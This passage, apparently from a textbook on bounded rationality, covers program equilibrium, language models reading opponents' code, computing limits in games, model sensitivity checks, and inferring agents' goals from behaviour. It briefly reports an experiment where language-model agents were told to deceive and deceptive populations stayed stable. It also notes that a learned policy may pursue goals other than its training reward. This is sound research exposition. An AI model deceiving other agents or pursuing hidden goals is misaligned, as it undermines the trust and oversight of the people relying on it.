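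Two differently written programs can also cooperate if each does so on finding a proof that the other will cooperate, and each allows extra characters in the proof for a longer opponent. For an opponent of ℓ characters, any allowance above 6 × f(2^ℓ) is enough, where f again grows faster than E(c × log k) but more slowly than k. If E(k) is proportional to k and f(k) is (log₂ k)², this threshold is 6ℓ², or six million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters.

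These conditions describe how budgets must grow, but not the smallest k that works. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for two FairBots as an open problem. A programmer who picks k = 10,000 therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the programs will cooperate.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked the result for large k with the proof checker Lean, using proofs written mostly by language-model agents. They also showed that, whatever the budget, FairBot defects against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and the mirror image cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with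 a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

Other pairings depend on whether a program can prove that a search failed. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. The program therefore defects. If every failed search guaranteed a proof of at most k characters of what the program does next, this program would have found the proof that it defects. Proving that a search failed may therefore take a longer proof than the search allows.

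FairBot has this problem with an opponent that cooperates only because its own search fails. For one such opponent, Duclaux and colleagues show that finding the necessary proof in time would settle an open question about how long a proof system needs to prove that it has no short contradictions. Depending on the answer, either both programs cooperate or FairBot exploits the other.

Even with a fixed set of programs, there may be several equilibria. Among eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria in which both players are certain to cooperate, equilibria in which both are certain to defect, and one in which both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose FairBot with probability at least 1/9. They also simulated populations in which successful programs spread. Every starting population they tried ended in cooperation under one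 answer to the open questions about proof length, and 96% did under the other.

All this requires a program to see something that reveals how its opponent will behave. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the definite outcomes are the same as in the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect.

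### Language models as authors and readers

Searching for proofs is impractical for most programs, but a language model can read the code and predict what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the class names, and 84% when they disguised every name in the code.

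A reader can support cooperation even if some of its predictions are wrong. Suppose it copies the move it predicts and is right with probability p. With the payoffs above, an opponent expects 3p from cooperating and 4(1 − p) + p from defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above two thirds. At 88% accuracy, cooperating earns 2.64 and defecting 1.36. However, the strategies in the test came from a public library, and a player with money at stake could write code to fool the reader.

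In another experiment, pairs of agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten-round games. The agents then saw each other's code and results and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit for tat. The experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because players can reward and punish each other within ten rounds without reading any code.

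Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also told some agents to avoid deception, some to use it and some just to maximise their payoff. They used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the payoff maximisers took over.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with short written descriptions of strategies. One player decides whether to share a sum or keep it, and a language model makes the decision by applying that player's description to the other's. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with anyone who would share with it. When this strategy meets itself, the text allows both sharing and keeping. The language model chose sharing, so the interpreter is part of the specification here. *Policy-Conditioned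 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of opponents' code.

### Equal and slightly unequal computing power

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) uses a much simpler model of bounded computation. Each player commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats. The length of the repeating part, called the period, represents the player's computing power. Players can't respond to each other or choose between sequences at random, and each must use exactly the period assigned to it. They care about their long-run average payoff.

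The main example is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. If both players' sequences have the same period, at least one player wins no more than half the time. That player could switch to a sequence that wins every round, gaining at least 0.5 per round on average, so there is no equilibrium however long the period is.

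Suppose the periods are 2 and 3, with the first player repeating HT and the second repeating HTT. Over six rounds, each move in one pattern is paired with each move in the other once, so the sequences behave like independent random choices. Each player wins three times. The first could win four times by always playing tails, a gain of 1/6 per round. With periods of 100 and 101, the players can reduce the largest possible gain to about 0.005. Li and Deng proved that this gain shrinks to zero in every finite two-player game if the periods keep growing and stay almost equal but never identical.

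The result changes if players may use shorter periods than their maximum. Suppose the player with the longer period wins a fraction w of the rounds. That player could match the opponent's period, win every round and gain 1 − w. The opponent could reverse all its own moves and gain 2w − 1. At least one of these gains is 1/3 or more, so there is no equilibrium at any level of computing power.

Under classical no-trade theorems, rational people with the same prior beliefs won't trade just because they have different private information. Li and Deng treat an equilibrium as "no trade" and the lack of one as trade, and conclude that identical agents may trade while slightly different ones don't. The mathematics is sound, but players in matching pennies don't buy or sell anything, and the lack of an equilibrium means that some player always has a reason to change strategy, not that both want a deal.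 Their measure of computing power is also unusual, because a player with period 101 can't alternate heads and tails but one with period 100 can.

### One game under several limits

Matching pennies shows how much the outcome of a game can depend on the form of the limit. The table applies several of the limits above to this game, including a random choice of sequence, which Li and Deng exclude.

| Limit on each player | Equilibrium in matching pennies |
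|---|---|
| None | Both toss a coin |
| Randomising costs more than a fixed move | None |
| First 10,000 steps free, later steps costly | Both toss a coin |
| Fixed sequences, periods of 100 and 101 | Approximate, with a possible gain of 0.005 |
| Fixed sequences, both with period 100 | None |
| Fixed sequences, any period up to a maximum | None |
| Period of 100, sequence chosen at random | Both toss a coin for each place in the sequence |

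One toss gives a probability of exactly one half, so the free steps are enough here, though not in rock-paper-scissors. Two players with the same period also have an equilibrium if they can choose their sequences at random, since neither can then prepare a sequence that beats the other's. "The players have limited computing power" fits every row of the table except the first, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model has an equilibrium. The modeller also has to state what is limited, whether exceeding the limit is impossible or only lowers a player's payoff, and whether players can choose their programs at random.

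## Checking which assumptions produce the result

Someone who saw only one version of matching pennies could easily overgeneralize its result. To guard against this, a reader can change a finished model's assumptions and run it again. The first step is to separate the code that expresses the theory from the code that the programmer added only to make the program run.

### Theory and coding detail

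Psychologists who build computer models of thinking have argued about the distinction between a specification and an implementation. A *specification* states what the theory requires. An *implementation* is one program that meets those requirements, and it also contains whatever else the programmer had to decide. Addyman and French (2012), in *Computational Modeling in Cognitive Science*, complained that modellers still worked as they had 25 or even 35 years earlier, each in a favourite programming language, and wanted models that other people could easily obtain and use. Cooper and Guest (2014), in *Implementations are not specifications*, agreed that models should be as freely available as data, but warned against confusing a program with the theory behind it.

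Rerunning someone's code reproduces the result even if an accident in the code caused it. A stricter check is to have a second programmer write a new program from the specification alone. If the two programs give different results, either one of them has a bug or the specification leaves out something that affects the result.

Guest and Martin's *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science* emphasises the benefits of writing the program, which forces theorists to fill gaps like the philosopher's undefined G. Olivia Guest is an author of both papers, and the two arguments are compatible. In Simon's verbal account of satisficing, the standard falls when satisfactory options are scarce. Whoever wrote `satisfice` also had to decide how far it falls each time and in what order the program goes through the options. Needing those decisions to write the program doesn't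 make them part of Simon's theory.

### Varying what the theory leaves open

When `satisfice` started with a standard of 2 and lowered it by 0.5 at a time, it rented out the field in Milnor's table of crops, as maximin did. This might suggest that satisficers are cautious, which we can test by varying the two choices that the theory doesn't settle.

| | Renting listed first | Wheat listed first |
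|---|---|---|
| Standard falls by 0.5 | Rent | Rent |
| Standard falls by 2 | Rent | Wheat |

Suppose the original program is the one in the top left corner. Changing only the order of the list or only the size of the step does not affect the result. A modeller who tested one change at a time would conclude that the result depends on neither, but it fails when both change together.

The reason is that only renting meets a standard above 0 but no higher than 1. With any step smaller than 2, the standard falls in that range at some point, but a step of 2 skips it. The result therefore depends on the step size, so a modeller who wants to claim that satisficers are cautious has to add a condition on the step to the theory and find some evidence that people meet it.

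Other details are harmless. If we replace `>=` with `>` in `bounds_program`, the seller rejects an offer of exactly 200,000, but the guarantee of half the best offer still holds. Any offer the seller accepts early is more than half of 400,000. If the seller accepts none early, the best offer was at most 200,000 and the last was at least 100,000.

Ten choices with two settings each give 1,024 versions of a program, and a computer can often run them all. With more choices, the modeller can test a random sample. If the result holds in all 300 of 300 randomly chosen versions, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of all versions. But these tests cover only the alternatives the modeller thought to list. The second programmer is useful here too, because that person will probably fill some gaps differently, including gaps where neither of them noticed there was a choice.

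### Can a bounded model fit anything?

Many economists doubt that anyone could list all the possible models of bounded rationality. Christopher Sims called the territory outside standard equilibrium models a wilderness, and Thomas Sargent used the same image to explain that a researcher who gives up the discipline of equilibrium theory faces a great many choices. Rubinstein similarly worries that there are infinitely many plausible models of imperfect choosers, so he suggests that rationality may be more a constraint on the modeller than an assumption about people.

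The rational model can also fit any single choice, as he points out, because we can always suppose that the person liked the chosen option best. It makes predictions only because it requires the same ranking to explain choices from every set of options. With three options, a person may face any of three pairs or the full set, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns of choice. Only six of these fit a single ranking. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 patterns fit one.

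A model of a satisficer can be just as restrictive. Suppose someone always looks at the options in the same order, takes the first satisfactory one, and settles for the last if none is satisfactory. These choices also fit a ranking that puts the satisfactory options first, in the order they are looked at, and then the unsatisfactory ones in reverse order. With three options, the model therefore allows the same six patterns. But if the modeller may assume a new order for each set of options, the model allows all 24 patterns, so it predicts nothing. The objection is strongest against models whose parameters the modeller can reset for every observation, and a rational model with constantly shifting preferences has the same fault.

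One way to limit this freedom is to derive the procedure from a stated cost. Many models assume that people choose option a with a probability proportional to

e^(Q(a)/σ),

where Q(a) is the option's value and σ determines how noisy the choices are. This is the *softmax* rule. On its own it looks like an arbitrary way to add mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a derivation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which people pay for information about their options and buy the best amount. For options that look alike beforehand, the softmax rule follows, and σ is the price of information. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time when it is worth $1 more, σ is $1. The rule then predicts 88% for a difference of $2 and 95% for $3, and either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

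Like Halpern and Pass's penalties, the cost must be set using evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain, such as the independent measurements that resource-rational analysts recommend.

Different explanations lead to the same formula, so a good fit doesn't confirm the one about information. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume people always take their best option, and that choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects the options' values. Some machine-learning researchers instead give the agent a direct preference for randomising, and others treat the randomness as error.

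Researchers can distinguish accounts that predict the same choices by also measuring how people choose. The satisficer with a fixed list makes the same choices as someone who compares every option, but stops looking at the first satisfactory one. Researchers could tell the two apart by recording which options people inspect. Similarly, giving people less time to inspect options should make their choices noisier if the noise comes from missing information, but not if it comes from tastes that the observer can't see. Such measurements also need assumptions, for example that people consider the options they look at.

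### Simon's objection to armchair models

Simon read a draft of the book in which Rubinstein raised the worry about plausible models, and Rubinstein printed parts of Simon's letters in the last chapter. Simon objected that the models had almost no empirical support beyond a few experiments by Tversky and Kahneman. His own idea of limited rationality came from observing how Milwaukee's city government drew up its budget. Facts, he wrote, "do not come from the armchair, but from careful observation and experimentation". He also thought Rubinstein had ignored a large literature in psychology and artificial intelligence, in which researchers had turned evidence about human problem solving into programs that reproduced the behaviour in detail. In his view, economists didn't need more models until they had evidence about which ones were worth building.

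Rubinstein answered that economists build models for different purposes. Some want to predict behaviour or give advice, and he thought Simon had assumed that these were the only aims. Others use models to sharpen their intuition. Rubinstein wanted to work out how the concepts people use to think about economic situations are connected, much as a logician studies truth without predicting how people will talk. In Harold Hotelling's model of vendors on a main street, for example, each vendor moves towards the centre to gain a larger share of customers. Real vendors have other motives and may set up elsewhere, but Rubinstein still finds it useful to know exactly how this motive works. He was interested in satisficing because it sounds like a reasonable part of making decisions, whether or not anyone had shown it to be common. He did agree that departures from the rational model should rest on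 some observation of what drives people.

This is a good defence of results that follow from their assumptions. Two grim machines with between two and nine states each can cooperate for ten rounds, and no survey of players could change that. But if an economist uses the same model to explain why people cooperate, Simon is right to demand evidence. Infinitely many models are plausible, so sounding reasonable is also too weak a test for choosing among them. An auditor therefore has to find out which kind of claim the author is making before deciding what evidence to ask for.

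### Programs with no stated goal

Some programs, like the mail sorter, contain no statement of their information or goals. The house seller's `expected_price_program` holds only five thresholds, and nobody could recover the distribution of offers from them because many distributions produce the same five. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour could come from machines that react directly to what they sense, with the world serving as its own best model. With a *learned policy*, training adjusts a large set of numbers until the program does well, and nobody writes the resulting rule.

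These programs refute the claim that a program must represent its information and goals internally, but people still made choices about both when building them. Someone used a distribution and a criterion to calculate the thresholds, and someone chose the robot's sensors and connected them to its motors. The people who train a policy choose the data and the reward. But a learned policy may pursue something other than that reward, so an auditor can't rely on the trainers' notes and may have only the program's behaviour as evidence.

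### What a capable agent's behaviour reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that behaviour can reveal a good deal about what an agent has learned. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The paper defines a *world model* as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely a door is to open when a robot pushes it. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

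- turn left first, then push the door 20 times and have it open at most r times;
- turn right first, then push the door 20 times and have it open more than r times.

The robot can't influence the door, so it can only pick the likelier alternative. If the door opens on 35% of pushes, the chance of at most six openings is 42%, and the chance of at most seven is 60%. A robot that maximises its chance of success will therefore turn right for every r up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The investigator, who never watches the door, sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability of its opening as 7/20, or 35%.

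The theorem covers agents that are less than perfect. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the investigator can estimate it with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and sequences of up to 1,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07 even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. For rare events, the error can be much larger relative to the probability. With P = 0.001, sequences of up to 101 sub-goals and a perfect agent, it could be 0.0045, more than four times the probability. A very capable agent can therefore still know little about a rare accident.

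The proof assumes a finite world with fixed transition probabilities, where the agent sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't randomise its actions. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the proof's condition on success rates. Richens and colleagues still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

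The theorem may not apply to Brooks's robots, because it requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the value of any particular probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. The theorem also shows only that someone could extract a model from a capable agent's choices, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

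Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *good regulator theorem* of 1970 establishes less than that. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under strong assumptions, the controller doesn't randomise. The theorem is often said to prove that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, but a controller that takes the same action in every state doesn't randomise either.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, a robot could toss a coin between left and right and still meet the requirement, so we would learn nothing from its choice. The result also holds for agents that see only part of the world, or even none of it, because the goals in the proof concern the real state of the world.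 An agent can reach such a goal by wandering at random, without knowing that it has succeeded, and only has to reason about its first move. If the goals instead concern what the agent observes, the result fails, because an agent to which every state looks the same doesn't need to know how the states differ. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to be quick.

Outside these conditions, several world models may fit the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given all the models that fit.

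### A maximiser and a minimiser that act alike

The investigator at the door chose the robot's goal and assumed the robot was trying to achieve it. Usually an observer knows neither what an agent wants nor how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe an agent as a *reward function*, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour.

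Suppose we watch someone who takes an umbrella whenever it rains and leaves it at home whenever it is dry. Here are two programs that do this:

```
actions = ["umbrella", "nothing"]
reward = {("rain", "umbrella"): 1, ("rain", "nothing"): 0,
          ("dry", "umbrella"): 0,  ("dry", "nothing"): 1}

def maximiser(weather):
    return max(actions, key=lambda a: reward[weather, a])

def minimiser(weather):
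    return min(actions, key=lambda a: -reward[weather, a])
```

The first person likes to stay dry, dislikes carrying things and plans perfectly. The second wants to get soaked in the rain and carry an umbrella in the sun, but always chooses the option they want less. In the rain, the first person, a maximiser, values taking the umbrella at 1 and leaving it at 0, and takes it because 1 is higher. The second, a minimiser, values taking it at −1 and leaving it at 0, and takes it because −1 is lower. A third person might want nothing in particular and follow the same rule out of habit.

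More observations won't distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser. If we offer a raincoat worth 0.7 in the rain, the maximiser compares 0.7 with 1, the minimiser compares −0.7 with −1, and both still take the umbrella. A forum post on the paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this to two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. A physicist could use either theory, but someone who wants to help the person with the umbrella needs to know which description is right, because handing over the umbrella in the rain makes the maximiser better off and the minimiser worse off.

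Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning the maximiser into the minimiser takes a minus sign and one changed word, so their lengths are nearly the same in any ordinary programming language. They also argue that a realistic description of a person is longer than the implausible ones, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, while the habit explanation only lists the behaviour. This second claim is a conjecture, supported by informal evidence such as how much people disagree about what is rational.

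We have good reason to dismiss the perfect minimiser, since evolution would hardly produce a creature that reliably defeats its own aims, but that reason comes from an assumption about how planners arise, not from watching this person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some such assumption, and that people must share many of them, because they often agree about what others want. In practice, the difficult cases are less extreme. If someone goes out without an umbrella on one rainy day in ten, they may have forgotten it, or they may not mind a little rain.

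### Assumptions that narrow down the goal

Even if we assume that people plan well, we can only partly work out their goals from their behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually by assuming that the agent plans well. Economists have a similar method, and Rawat and Rust compare the two. For an agent with ten states and two actions, behaviour supplies ten independent numbers, but by their count the rewards, beliefs and discount factor that explain it contain 211.

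Suppose someone never goes to the library, because the walk costs them 1 and they get nothing from being there. Next period's rewards count for 0.9 of this period's. The two columns below describe people who behave identically:

| Action | First person's reward | Second person's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the library | −1 | 8 |
| Stay in the library | 0 | −1 |
| Leave the library | 0 | −10 |

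The second person seems to love going to the library, but going in and leaving in the next period is worth 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. Staying forever is also worth −1, since the later losses add up to 9. Neither person goes. We constructed the second column by picking a value of 10 for being in the library, then adding 0.9 × 10 to the reward for each action that ends there and subtracting 10 from the reward for each action that starts there. Any other value would also work. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour determines the reward function only up to adjustments of this kind.

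The difference matters if the library starts closing after one period and sending everyone home. The first person still stays at home, but the second starts going, because they can collect 8, lose 1 in the next period and avoid the charge for leaving.

Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that narrow the possibilities:

- **A known reward for one action in each state.** If we assume that staying put is worth 0 everywhere, the second column is ruled out. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit past behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for new situations may fail.
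- **Accurate beliefs.** The researcher assumes that people know the true probabilities, and estimates those from data.
- **A second environment.** Watching the same agent where actions have sufficiently different effects determines the rewards up to a constant. Seeing what people do after the library changes its hours is an example.
- **A known goal.** Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so researchers used the directions of their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

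The first three narrow down the reward function only for someone who accepts the assumption about planning. A second environment can't distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser, because they act alike in every environment.

An investigator who set the robot's goal can tell whether it is trying to succeed or fail. If the robot at the door were trying to fail, it would turn left for small values of r and right for large ones, which no robot trying to succeed would do, whatever the door's probability. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) develops this idea as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. A program learns how behaviour relates to rewards on tasks where the rewards are known, then uses that relationship to infer rewards on tasks where they are unknown. The method assumes that people plan in much the same way in both kinds of task. This assumption can fail, because someone who is careful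 when a researcher pays for correct answers may be careless when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

The assumption about planning doesn't have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out precisely how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards become wrong. But an observer who makes only weak assumptions can infer little. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning, and assumes only that its average performance approaches the best possible. In general, an observer can then learn no more than the agent's preferred action in each state. An observer who assumes softmax choices can learn more, but the paper notes that this isn't a realistic model of limited reasoning, since the agent would have to know the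 value of every action perfectly.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept that several reward functions may remain possible and choose what works best under the least favourable one. This is useful once other assumptions have ruled out some of the candidates. If the maximiser and the minimiser are both still possible, whatever we do with the umbrella may be wrong, and the most cautious choice is to toss a coin.

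An auditor can also check which predictions hold under all the remaining reward functions, just as a sensitivity check compares versions of a program. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some predictions do hold under all of them. If we pay each person 2 for every walk to the library, a visit becomes worth 1 to both, and both start going. An auditor could accept that forecast without knowing which column is right, but would need to know before accepting a forecast about the new closing time.
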